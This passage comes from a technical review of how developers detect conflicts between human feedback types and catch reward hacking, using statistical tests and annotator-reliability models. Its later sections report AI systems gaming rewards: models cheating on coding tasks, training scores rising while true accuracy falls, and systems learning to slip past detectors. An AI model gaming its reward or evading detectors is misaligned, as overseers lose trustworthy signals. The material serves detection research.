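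The last column is calculated from the published results. For Dsouza and Kovatchev it is a range, because the agreement figures include an unreported number of ties in both channels. Reversals look similar in the two human datasets as a share of all comparisons, but among comparisons where a reversal was possible, they were clearly rarer when the same people used both formats. A developer who reports only the overall rate could lower it just by encouraging ties.

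Dsouza and Kovatchev argue that ratings and rankings may measure different things, partly because agreement was weaker across the two formats than within one. But this was true only after they removed items on which two annotators using the same format differed sharply, a filter that by construction raises agreement within a format. In the full data, changing the person reduced agreement more than changing the format did. Kappa was 0.38 between two people's ratings and 0.40 between two people's rankings, compared with 0.50 between one person's ratings and the same person's rankings.

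They also found that items that were ambiguous in one format were often not ambiguous in the other, which is harder to explain away. They called an item ambiguous if its two annotators differed by at least three points, and the overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. Some of the mismatch is noise, because with two annotators per item, one careless answer can make an item look ambiguous. Still, a developer who looks for difficult items in the rankings will miss many of the items that divide people when they rate.

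None of the annotators repeated a format, so the study can't show how often they would have contradicted themselves within a single format. Other work suggests that people do this quite often. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 per cent where they had called it "slightly better". Zhao and colleagues' annotators, who were specialists in Chinese painting, were more consistent. When they repeated some of their comparisons of paintings within the same phase of the work, they gave the same answer between 78 and 93 per cent of the time, depending on the expert.

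It is also unclear whether rankings or ratings are noisier. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that rankings were more consistent, but Zhao and colleagues did. In the latter study, five experts judged each painting in both formats. All five agreed on 42 per cent of pairs when they compared paintings directly, but on 29 per cent when the researchers derived the preferences from their scores. The experts used the scale very differently, with one giving the top or bottom score 10 per cent of the time and another 81 per cent, even though all of them could consult reference paintings for each level.

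### Rating and ranking in one sitting

Ratings and rankings can agree much more closely. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA built for training reward models. Annotators scored each of two answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The correlation between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

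The procedure accounts for much of this. Someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second a moment later, so ratings and rankings collected in one sitting are far from independent. The researchers also kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair, and discarded the 10 per cent of pairs on which even those three were far apart. This cleaning raised agreement between annotators' preferences from a moderate weighted kappa of 0.49 to 0.84. It makes sense for training, but it removes the cases most useful to a developer looking for conflict.

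Even so, the scores did not capture some preferences. Annotators could not call a tie, and when two answers had equal helpfulness scores, the combined preference still favoured one of them 45.5 per cent of the time. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take this to suggest that rankings can separate answers that a five-point scale can't. They also report that reward models trained on preferences derived from ratings did comparatively poorly in early experiments.

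### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often a judge's scores on a five-point scale disagreed with its own pairwise verdicts. The rate was 23 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, 28 per cent for GPT-4o and 37 per cent for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The paper introduces the problem as lower-scored answers winning comparisons, but its count, like Bansal and colleagues', also includes pairs tied in only one of the two formats. The rates are probably lower than Bansal and colleagues' partly because the researchers balanced the *TrustJudge* test set so that every score was equally common. Its pairs would then include more large differences in quality than pairs drawn from five answers by one small model.

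The most interesting result for an alarm is that two models of the same size had very different conflict rates on the same items. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 30 per cent, while a version of it trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model known for mathematics, had a rate of 59 per cent. The increase must come from the judge, since the items didn't change. The researchers suggest that the extra training damaged the model's ability to judge. But conflict rates don't closely follow a judge's general ability, as the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 had a lower rate than the 27-billion-parameter version.

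Part of the conflict comes from coarse scores. When the researchers used a 100-point scale and averaged the scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it, the conflict rate fell from 23 to 15 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28 to 23 per cent for GPT-4o. Some of the remaining conflict may come from the counting rule, because nearly every tie in the pairwise verdicts counts as a conflict once scores are almost continuous.

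A wide rating scale can still produce many ties if the judge uses few of its values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs, the scores tied 59.8 per cent of the time, while direct comparisons tied only 3.9 per cent of the time. So at least 55.9 per cent of the pairs tied on scores but had a winner in the direct comparison. By Bansal and colleagues' measure, GPT-5 would look about as inconsistent as GPT-3.5.

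When GPT-5 gave two answers the same score but a separate reference score differed, its pairwise verdict picked the better answer 78.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose from 66 per cent where the reference difference was small to 94 per cent where it was large. The ratings and rankings disagreed here because the equal scores left out differences in quality that GPT-5 could detect when it compared the answers directly.

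Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from a much smaller study. Two OpenAI models judged 29 closely matched pairs, comparing each pair 50 times and scoring each answer 50 times. The average difference in scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both regularly declared a winner. On average, about 14 per cent of a model's verdicts on a pair went against its majority verdict, and for over a quarter of the pairs the share was more than 20 per cent. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can make a negligible difference look like a real one. The scores may understate the differences, though, since they averaged over 9 and had little room to rise.

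The two results are compatible if the value of a pairwise verdict depends on the size of the true difference. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues similarly that, for AI judges in general, the comparisons that contribute most to measures of inconsistency are often close ones, which matter least for recovering the overall ranking. Scores are also unstable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored the same answer ten times, and at least 20% of the scores differed from the judge's most frequent score.

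### Demonstrations

Few comparable measurements include demonstrations. Metz and colleagues note that few empirical studies compare types of feedback at all, and call for experiments with people to find realistic biases for each type. Ghosal and colleagues collected demonstrations and rankings from the same people, but to test how accurately each revealed a known reward, not how often the two conflicted.

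The same feedback could also yield a very low or a very high conflict rate, depending on how researchers interpret demonstrations. A demonstration doesn't include a comparison with other answers, so the researcher has to assume one. Metz and colleagues treat a demonstration as better than random behaviour. Almost any annotator would agree, so the conflict rate would be close to zero. Brown and colleagues, in the method described earlier, treat it as better than whatever the system produces. Under that rule, every annotator who prefers the system's answer to a human-written one creates a conflict, and a system that writes better than its demonstrators would produce conflicts constantly.

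In a fairer test, people would write answers and, some weeks later, rate and rank them among the system's answers without knowing which were their own. Someone who consistently preferred the system's answers would contradict their own demonstration, and neither a second panel nor a convenient assumption could explain the contradiction. They might, however, be better at judging than at writing.

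## Statistical tests that separate conflict from noise

Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators reversed their own preferences in 12 per cent of cases when they switched format, so a test that flagged every contradiction would produce many false positives. A better approach is anomaly detection, in which the developer predicts how much conflict a sound process would produce and then tests whether the real feedback contains more.

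### The noise floor

Suppose two channels each pick the better of two answers 88 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They conflict whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on about 21 per cent of items (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). The expected number of conflicts in a batch of 100 items is therefore about 21, with a standard deviation of about 4 (√(100 × 0.21 × 0.79)). If 34 items conflict, that is 3.2 standard deviations above the expected number. Noise alone would produce at least that many conflicts in roughly one batch out of 500.

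This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that each channel is right 88 per cent of the time. If each is right only 85 per cent of the time, 34 conflicts is just under two standard deviations above the expected number. At 80 per cent, the expected number is 32, so 34 is unremarkable.

Developers rarely know how often annotators are right, but they can ask the same question twice and count how often people contradict themselves. Two equally noisy channels should conflict with each other as often as each conflicts with itself. If the channels contradict themselves at different rates, d₁ and d₂, and each rate is the same for every item, the noise floor is:

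c = ½ × (1 − √((1 − 2d₁)(1 − 2d₂)))

In the study described earlier, people who repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days changed their minds 32 per cent of the time. Two channels that noisy would produce 32 conflicts in 100 items through noise alone. Repeating the comparisons sooner would give a lower figure, but partly because people remember their choices, so it would underestimate the noise. When several annotators judge the same items, statisticians can also estimate each annotator's accuracy from the pattern of agreement.

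Mistakes usually aren't independent either, which makes conflict rarer. If half the items are easy (98 per cent right) and half are hard (78 per cent right) in both channels, average accuracy is still 88 per cent, but the expected conflict rate falls from 21 to 19 per cent. If both channels always made the same mistakes, they would never conflict. The same applies to groups of AI evaluators. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), using different models or random seeds doesn't guarantee different errors.

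### Posterior predictive checks

In the earlier example with an accurate answer and a polished one, ten demonstrations and ten opposing rankings left the developer's belief at 0.5, as if there were no evidence. A posterior predictive check recovers the warning that this number hides. The developer fits the reward to all the feedback, uses the fitted reward and the human models to simulate many new sets of feedback, and counts the conflicts in each. The p-value is the share of simulated sets with at least as many conflicts as the real one:

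p = P(T(y_sim) ≥ T(y) | y)

Here y is the real feedback, y_sim is simulated feedback and T is the number of conflicts. In the example, a typical simulated set of ten pairs would contain about two conflicts, and almost no set would contain ten.

Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013) note in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* that this check is too cautious because it uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) instead fits the model to one part of the data and tests it on the rest.

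Holding out data doesn't help, however, if the developer also estimates the noise level from the conflicts. With 34 conflicts in 100 items, the best-fitting accuracy for two equally good channels is about 78 per cent. A model that assumes this accuracy also predicts 34 conflicts in the next 100 items, so it passes the test. The developer needs to estimate the noise level from other data, such as repeated questions or questions with known answers.

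### Node-splitting

Conflicting data can also distort a model's estimates without making it fit badly. Presanis and colleagues found this when they estimated the severity of the 2009 influenza pandemic in England. Their combined model showed no obvious lack of fit, but it pushed the estimated share of infections that cause symptoms implausibly low.

Node-splitting looks for such conflicts directly. Presanis and colleagues developed their version for evidence synthesis, which estimates quantities like the number of infections from many imperfect sources. They take a quantity θ that two groups of evidence share and split it into two copies, θₐ and θ_b. They estimate each copy from one group alone, then ask whether the difference δ = θₐ − θ_b could plausibly be zero:

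c = 2 × min{P(δ > 0), 1 − P(δ > 0)}

A value near 0 means the two groups conflict. The formula assumes that the groups are independent and that δ has a symmetric distribution with a single peak.

One example combined 12 sources of data on HIV among women in prenatal clinics. Two small studies about women who injected drugs conflicted with the rest. One estimated how many women injected drugs, based on 12 who did among 882. The other estimated how many women who injected drugs had HIV, based on 10 who did among 473.

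With human feedback, the developer could split the reward into two copies and estimate one from demonstrations and the other from rankings. When there are only two hypotheses, as in the example of accuracy and polish, c is the probability that the two copies match. After one demonstration and one opposing ranking, c is 21 per cent, compared with 79 per cent if both had favoured the same answer. After ten demonstrations and ten opposing rankings, c is about four in a billion.

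The test works only if both groups have enough data. In the influenza study, blood tests conflicted with official estimates of the number of symptomatic cases among children. The test found no conflict among adults because there were so few blood samples. A handful of demonstrations would probably pass for the same reason, whatever they contained.

Each split also adds another chance of a false alarm. A developer who tested 20 independent splits, for example on different topics, at the usual 5 per cent level would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) adjusts the results for the number of splits.

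### The Sargan-Hansen test

Economists and epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate causal effects without an experiment. To learn how body weight affects blood pressure, they may use an instrument, such as a gene variant that changes weight and affects blood pressure in no other way. Estimates of the same effect from different instruments should agree, and the Sargan-Hansen test checks whether they do.

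*An augmented Mendelian randomization approach provides causality of brain imaging features* sets out the steps. Researchers estimate the effect using all the instruments and calculate what it leaves unexplained in the outcome. They then measure how well the instruments predict this remainder, as a share of variance R², and multiply by the number of people, N:

J = N × R²

If the instruments are valid and strong, J follows a chi-squared distribution with k − m degrees of freedom, where k is the number of instruments and m the number of effects. A large J means that at least one instrument is invalid.

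Feedback channels aren't instruments in the strict sense, but the same idea works for any independent estimates x₁, x₂ and so on of one quantity:

J = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the standard error of each estimate, x̄ is the precision-weighted average of the estimates, and the degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of channels. Suppose a developer puts all the channels on the same scale and estimates how much an extra paragraph adds to an answer's reward. Demonstrations give −0.4, rankings 0.3 and ratings 0.1, each with a standard error of 0.2. The average is 0 and J is 6.5, just above the 5 per cent threshold of 5.99.

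J falls below the new threshold of 3.84 whether the developer drops the demonstrations (J = 0.5) or the rankings (J = 3.1). The demonstrations seem more likely to be at fault, but the developer can't determine from this test which of the two to distrust.

The J test can also miss a conflict. In simulations with two instruments, *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) found that the test had very little power at a strict threshold if either instrument was weak, meaning that the instrument barely affected the supposed cause. A feedback channel with a large standard error would reduce the test's power in the same way. Parente and Santos Silva (2011) argue in *A cautionary note on tests for overidentifying restrictions* that these tests reveal little about whether the instruments are valid. The test compares estimates only with one another, so J would stay small if demonstrations, rankings and ratings all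 overvalued length by the same amount.

### Why a failed test doesn't name the fault

All three tests assume that the channels reflect one reward, that the human model and noise level for each channel are right, and that the channels' errors are independent. When the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions must be false, but the test doesn't show which. Thirty-four conflicts could mean that annotators are careless, that they read the instructions differently in each format, or that the system has learned to please one group of them.

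Presanis and colleagues describe node-splitting as a pointer to where further analysis is needed. With only two channels, it can't show which is the odd one out, because the distance between demonstrations and rankings is the same in both directions. A third channel can show this, but the odd one out may be right, so finding the cause of the conflict takes new data. In the ibuprofen example, lay annotators' rankings and ratings could together outvote the doctors.

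### Single items and large batches

Even a good estimate of the noise floor doesn't make a conflict on one particular item strong evidence of gamed feedback. Suppose that channels conflict on 14 per cent of ordinary items, close to the rate of strict reversals in Bansal and colleagues' human data, and on 60 per cent of gamed items, a figure chosen for illustration. If π is the share of items that are gamed, the probability that a conflict points to a gamed item is:

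P(gamed | conflict) = 0.60π / (0.60π + 0.14(1 − π))

| Share of items gamed | Overall conflict rate | Flags that are right | Items needed to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.5% | 4% | About 45,000 |
| 10% | 18.6% | 32% | About 450 |

In the first case, a reviewer would have to check about 24 flagged items to find one that was gamed. Half of the flagged items would be gamed only if 19 per cent of all items were. If fresh annotators also produced a conflict on a flagged item, the chance that it was gamed would rise from 4 per cent to about 16 per cent, provided the two conflicts were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because closely matched answers tend to produce conflict every time.

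Large batches can reveal what single items can't. The last column of the table gives the number of items needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise in the conflict rate, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. It comes from the usual approximation:

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.14 × 0.86 / (rise in conflict rate)²

The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share of gamed items, so if that share is ten times smaller, the developer needs a hundred times as many items.

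Collecting 45,000 items doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the calculation treats the 14 per cent background rate as known exactly. The rise to be detected is less than half a percentage point. The background rate could easily rise by that much if the new batch contained more closely matched answers, and a larger sample would make a false alarm more likely.

Knowing where gamed items are likely to occur reduces the sample needed to detect them. If all the gamed items were among the longest tenth of answers, a gamed share of 1 per cent overall would be 10 per cent in that group. The developer could then detect the problem with about 450 long answers.

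The direction of the conflicts also helps separate gaming from noise. Gaming should produce conflicts in which the training channel prefers the newer system's answer and the held-out channel prefers the older one's. If noise produces equal numbers of conflicts in both directions, the developer can test for an imbalance without knowing the noise floor. If 1 per cent of items are gamed and all the conflicts on those items are in the same direction, the test would require about 32,000 items. But noise isn't always balanced, and Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that a small imbalance towards the training channel is normal.

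### Drift during training

A developer can also compare a system with its earlier versions by testing checkpoints, the copies saved during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on medical questions with a reward based on a checklist. The training score and a separate benchmark score rose together until about step 240, when the benchmark score peaked at 31.2 per cent. The training score then climbed to 72 per cent while the benchmark score declined, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. These figures imply that the benchmark score fell by only about three points, which someone watching it alone might have dismissed as noise.

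The 29-point gap at the peak wasn't a warning sign in itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score overstating every output's reward by the same amount still ranks the outputs correctly. A widening gap is more informative, although it can also come from a change in how the two scores are scaled.

Other measures can detect changes that averages hide. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked the correlation between reward and correctness over about 15,000 scored answers from a legal reasoning model. The reward climbed, but the correlation stayed near zero. On 320 held-out questions, training turned 141 right answers wrong and only 4 wrong answers right. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the full distributions of two rewards every 300 steps, because differences among the highest-scoring outputs affect training most and may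 barely change the average.

The exact start of gaming is harder to identify. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves, and recorded its scores with and without the bonus. They dated the start of gaming to the first step at which the average gap between the scores and the share of high-scoring answers that used the trick had both passed a threshold. In the six runs where gaming appeared, it began between steps 68 and 478. In one of those runs, different thresholds gave starting points from step 301 to step 443.

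*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on coding problems and found that the time at which cheating took over varied even between runs with identical settings. A model's initial rate of cheating did not determine that time either. The share of gamed items can therefore change quickly between checkpoints, and a flag that is right 4 per cent of the time at one checkpoint may be right 32 per cent of the time at a later one.

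This is a reason to test often, but repeated testing produces more false alarms unless the test uses e-values. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing is wrong. To test for the rise from 14 to 18.6 per cent, the developer starts at 1, then multiplies by 0.186/0.14 (1.33) after each conflict and by 0.814/0.86 (0.95) after each item without one. The developer raises the alarm if the product reaches 20. The risk of a false alarm stays below 5 per cent however often the developer tests. If a tenth of items are gamed, the alarm should take about 370 items on average.

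However, the developer has to guess the rate of conflict in advance. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) shows that a test designed for a rate of 80 per cent can be powerless when the true rate is 55 per cent. Likewise, a developer who expected conflict on 40 per cent of items would see the total shrink if the true rate were 18.6 per cent, and would probably miss the problem.

The noise floor can also change without flawed overseers or gamed feedback. As a system improves, its answers may become more alike in quality, which raises the conflict rate. Repeating some questions at every checkpoint would show whether annotators had also become less consistent within each type of feedback.

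### Detectors for gamed rewards

Some detectors look for unusual behaviour instead of counting conflicts. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced an early test of such detectors, Polynomaly, built from simulations of traffic and the COVID-19 response. In one simulation, an AI system controlled cars joining a motorway and earned reward for a high average speed. Small models merged normally, but larger ones stopped on the slip road, which kept the other traffic moving fast but made the average journey take longer. The change was abrupt, so the trend among smaller models gave little warning of it.

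Pan and colleagues tested detectors that measured how far a system's actions differed from those of a trusted system that people had checked. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random bad system as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The detectors scored between 45 and 89 per cent, and each fell below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks. Detection may be difficult partly because a system can differ from the trusted one by being better.

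*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The researchers train a reward model that keeps only the information relevant to preferences, and use its internal representation to measure how far each new answer lies from those of a model trained only on demonstrations. They flag an answer if they would expect fewer than, say, 1 per cent of the demonstration-trained model's answers to lie that far out. They use the share of flagged answers to measure gaming during training, and treat a sharp rise as a reason to stop early. The method worked across four language models and 15 datasets, but GPT-4 decided which answers counted as gamed, so the results also depend on its judgment. The researchers did not see the same pattern in standard reward models.

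AI models can also read the outputs and look for cheating. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,021 examples, and the best reached an AUROC of 96 per cent. The models wrongly flagged between 2.2 and 35.3 per cent of honest examples. Even the lowest rate is a problem when cheating is rare. If 1 per cent of items were gamed and the detector caught them all, only 31 per cent of its flags would be right. The four strongest models with full results were 11 to 16 points less accurate on long transcripts of AI systems using tools.

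Comparing outputs over time may detect gaming better than judging them one by one. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave detectors the training records without revealing the judge's hidden bias. Two monitors that read outputs step by step missed the gaming in three of six runs. An AI agent that compared early and late checkpoints found it in all six, and its estimates of when the gaming began were off by 20 steps on average. But each run contained only one artificial bias, and real judges have several at once.

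Other detectors use a model's internal activity. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of cheating often appeared there before they did in the final output, though it tested this on only one benchmark.

If developers use a good detector during training to withhold reward from suspicious answers, the system being trained has an incentive to find cheating that the detector misses. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) withholds reward in this way, using an auditor that first learns to recognise exploits found by a second model. Pan and colleagues had already warned that detectors used like this would need to withstand pressure from the system being trained. A fall in flags could then mean either that the system cheats less or that it has learned to avoid detection.

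## Finding unreliable annotators and unreliable answers

When a test finds more conflict than noise can explain, careless annotators are an obvious possible cause. Developers can often identify them by checking how well each person's judgments fit with everyone else's, even without knowing the right answers. These methods are nearly fifty years old and work well when people make different mistakes, but they fail when everyone makes the same mistake.

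### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The standard method comes from medicine. Several doctors had recorded the same patients' histories, sometimes differently. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates when nobody knew the true answers.

Their model gives each item a hidden true label and each label a prevalence, which is the share of items that truly have it. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label when a particular label is true. For a ranking, the labels could be "A is better", "tie" and "B is better", and one entry might show that an annotator calls a tie 30 per cent of the time when A is better.

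The problem is circular, because the developer needs the true labels to work out the matrices and the matrices to work out the true labels. The EM algorithm starts from a guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps. The expectation step estimates the true labels:

P(item i has true label k) ∝ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here πₖ is the prevalence of label k, yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave item i, and θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that annotator j gives label l when k is true. The maximisation step then recounts each annotator's record, using those probabilities in place of known answers:

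θⱼ(k, l) = Σ P(item i has true label k), over items that j labelled l / Σ P(item i has true label k), over all items that j labelled

The new prevalence is the average probability of each label. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal compare the same 100 pairs of answers. All three agree on 45 pairs. Ann alone disagrees on 13, Ben alone on 21 and Cal alone on 21. For simplicity, assume that the two answers in a pair are equally likely to be better and that each annotator's accuracy doesn't depend on which answer is better.

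Measured against the majority vote, Ann is right 87 per cent of the time and Ben and Cal are each right 79 per cent of the time. When Ann disagrees with both of them, the odds that she is right are (0.87/0.13) / (0.79/0.21)², or about 0.47, a probability of 32 per cent. Each of those 13 pairs therefore counts as 0.32 of a correct answer for Ann and 0.68 each for Ben and Cal. The recount lowers Ann's estimated accuracy to 85 per cent and the others' to 74 per cent. In the next round, the probability that Ann is right against both rises to 41 per cent. Dawid and Skene's abstract calls the algorithm "slow but sure", and here the probability passes 50 per cent only in the seventh round. It eventually settles at 62 per cent, with Ann's accuracy at 90 per cent and the others' at 70 per cent.

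The method overrules the majority on 13 pairs because of how often the annotators agree with one another. Ann agrees with Ben and with Cal on 66 pairs each, but Ben and Cal agree on only 58. If their mistakes are independent, the annotator who agrees most with the other two, Ann, is probably the most accurate.

Two annotators have only one agreement rate between them, which isn't enough to determine both their accuracies. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two AI models labelling its data, and used 400 human labels to set the starting values. As with the trust coefficients described earlier, the agreement rates would fit equally well if everyone's accuracy were reversed, so starting from the majority vote means assuming that most people are usually right.

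Full confusion matrices can correct for bias as well as carelessness. In an example from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Given their error rates and the fact that 80 per cent of items belong to category 2, the probability that category 1 is correct is only 11 per cent. It would still be only 34 per cent if both categories were equally common. An annotator who picks category 1 nine times out of ten, whatever the truth, has no effect on the result. One who favours category 1 but still picks it more often when it is correct remains useful, because the matrix corrects for the bias.

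Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to 45 English words, using judgments from up to 25 online workers on which sense a word had in each sentence. It produced confident labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the data cost less than half as much as data collected the conventional way.

### Hard items, spammers and pairwise comparisons

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on every item with the same true label. This is unrealistic for comparisons of chatbot answers, because some pairs are much closer in quality than others. An annotator who happens to get the close pairs will look unreliable.

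*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) presents GLAD, a model that estimates each item's difficulty and each annotator's skill. The probability of a correct label is F(skill × ease), where F is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. A mistake on an easy item therefore lowers an annotator's estimated skill more than a mistake on a hard one. GLAD beat majority voting on simulated and real image labels. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) found that Dawid and Skene's model doesn't reproduce some patterns in real rating data, and added effects for each item.

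*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for identifying annotators who click through the work to get paid. MACE assumes that for each item an annotator either gives the true label or spams by picking a label out of habit, regardless of the item. It estimates how often each person spams and which labels they tend to pick when they do. The method doesn't need any known answers, and it performed well even under adversarial conditions.

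CrowdBT adapts the approach to pairwise comparisons. Instead of a hidden label for each pair, it estimates a reward for each output and a reliability η for each annotator:

P(annotator picks A) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

Here p is the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins. At η = 1 the annotator follows the shared rewards, at 0.5 they guess, and at 0 they consistently pick the worse output. Since each output appears in several pairs, the method can assess an annotator's choice between two outputs that nobody else compared. For example, if others prefer B to C and C to A, an annotator who prefers A to B will get a somewhat lower reliability estimate.

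### Preference data and AI judges

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid and Skene's model to the data that developers use to train chatbots. They estimate a confusion matrix with three labels (A, tie or B) for every annotator and average its diagonal to get a reliability score. They discard pairs that the model classifies as ties, and give the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agree on them. They report better results than with standard training methods that treat every pair alike.

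Their consistency measure runs from 0 to 1. Among equally reliable annotators, a 3–2 vote scores 0.03, a 4–1 vote 0.28 and a unanimous vote 1. But the formula that turns consistency into a training weight never goes below 0.5, so an evenly split pair still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues accept both direct choices and pairs of scores, and convert both into the same three labels. This is convenient for training, but their method can't then tell an annotator who ranks badly from one who ranks well and rates badly.

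Unreliable answers are harder to find when the judges are AIs, because AI judges tend to be wrong on the same questions. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to predict when the majority verdict of a panel of AI judges was wrong. They compared the uncertainty from Dawid and Skene's model with their own method, SCUR. SCUR also checks whether a judge's confidence fits the other judges' verdicts and, where the data allow, whether verdicts change when the answers being judged swap places or the marking instructions change. In the table, AUROC measures how well each method tells wrong verdicts from right ones. The last two columns show how many verdicts were wrong in the half that each method rated safest.

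| Benchmark | Judges | Majority wrong | AUROC, Dawid-Skene | AUROC, SCUR | Wrong in safest half, Dawid-Skene | Wrong in safest half, SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34% | 67% | 70% | 22% | 20% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19% | 67% | 73% | 12% | 8% |
| MMLU | 17 | 23% | 73% | 79% | 9% | 6% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37% | 64% | 65% | 27% | 24% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21% | 55% | 63% | 20% | 16% |

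SCUR did better on every benchmark, but often only slightly, and the LLMEval² results come from only 40 test items. More importantly, neither method came close to removing the errors. On Chatbot Arena, a set of conversations in which users chose between two chatbots, about a fifth of the safest verdicts were still wrong.

### One person, several channels

Reliability models usually estimate how reliable each person is, but a developer comparing channels also needs to know whether someone is unreliable only when giving ratings, or whether everyone's ratings are unreliable. The developer could treat each combination of person and channel as a separate worker, so that Ann's rankings and Ann's ratings get separate confusion matrices. This is a proposal, not an established method. The most similar recent application is *BayesPath* (2026), in which one AI model labels the same tissue slide several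 times from different views. Its estimated confusion matrix recovered the model's main misreadings, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without using the true labels. However, *BayesPath* estimates one matrix for the labeller, not one for each view.

To apply the idea to feedback, a developer would have several people rank and rate the same pairs of answers, then convert each pair of ratings into a win for either answer or a tie. Demonstrations are harder to include. The developer could count a person's own written answer as a vote for whichever of the two answers it resembles more, but that assumes people write the way they want the system to write.

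The estimated accuracies might look like this invented example:

| | Rankings | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 80% |
| Ben | 75% | 57% |
| Cal | 88% | 77% |
| Dee | 89% | 14% |

Ben is worse than Ann and Cal at both tasks, so he may need more training or more time. Everyone's ratings are less accurate than their rankings, which suggests a problem with the rating form. Dee's rankings are fine but her ratings are nearly always wrong, so she has probably read the scale upside down. The developer can make her ratings useful by reversing them. A single accuracy score for each person would have made Dee look like a poor annotator, and a single conflict rate between rankings and ratings would have hidden all three problems.

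The estimates need a fair amount of data. Even if the developer knew the true answers and everyone judged 100 pairs in each channel, the ten-point gap between Ann's rankings and ratings would be only two standard errors. The uncertainty is greater when the developer also has to estimate the answers.

A more serious problem is that the model can double-count a person's judgment when they give both a ranking and a rating. If Ann is right 80 per cent of the time and her rating repeats her ranking, the two together are still right 80 per cent of the time, but the model would put the probability that they are right at 94 per cent. The model would also overestimate the accuracy of both entries because they agree with each other. The developer could avoid this by estimating the accuracy of Ann's entries using only other people's judgments.

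The table also assumes that both channels have the same right answer. If people rank answers by how enjoyable they are and rate them by how accurate they are, the model has to treat one of the channels as full of mistakes. The developer can test this assumption by giving each channel its own hidden label. Suppose there is a 97 per cent probability that A is better according to the rankings, and a 96 per cent probability that B is better according to the ratings. If the channels' errors are independent, the probability that both results are correct is about 93 per cent, so careless mistakes are an unlikely explanation for the conflict.

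### When everyone makes the same mistake

All of these estimates assume conditional independence, which *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes as annotators making errors independently. When annotators share a weakness, the model can mistake unreliable annotators for reliable ones and vice versa.

Suppose five lay annotators and a doctor compare 100 pairs of medical answers. On 70 ordinary pairs, each lay annotator picks the better answer 90 per cent of the time. On the other 30, the worse answer sounds more confident, and each lay annotator picks it 90 per cent of the time. The doctor picks the better answer 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of pair.

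| | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Each lay annotator | 66% | 90% |
| Doctor | 95% | 68% |

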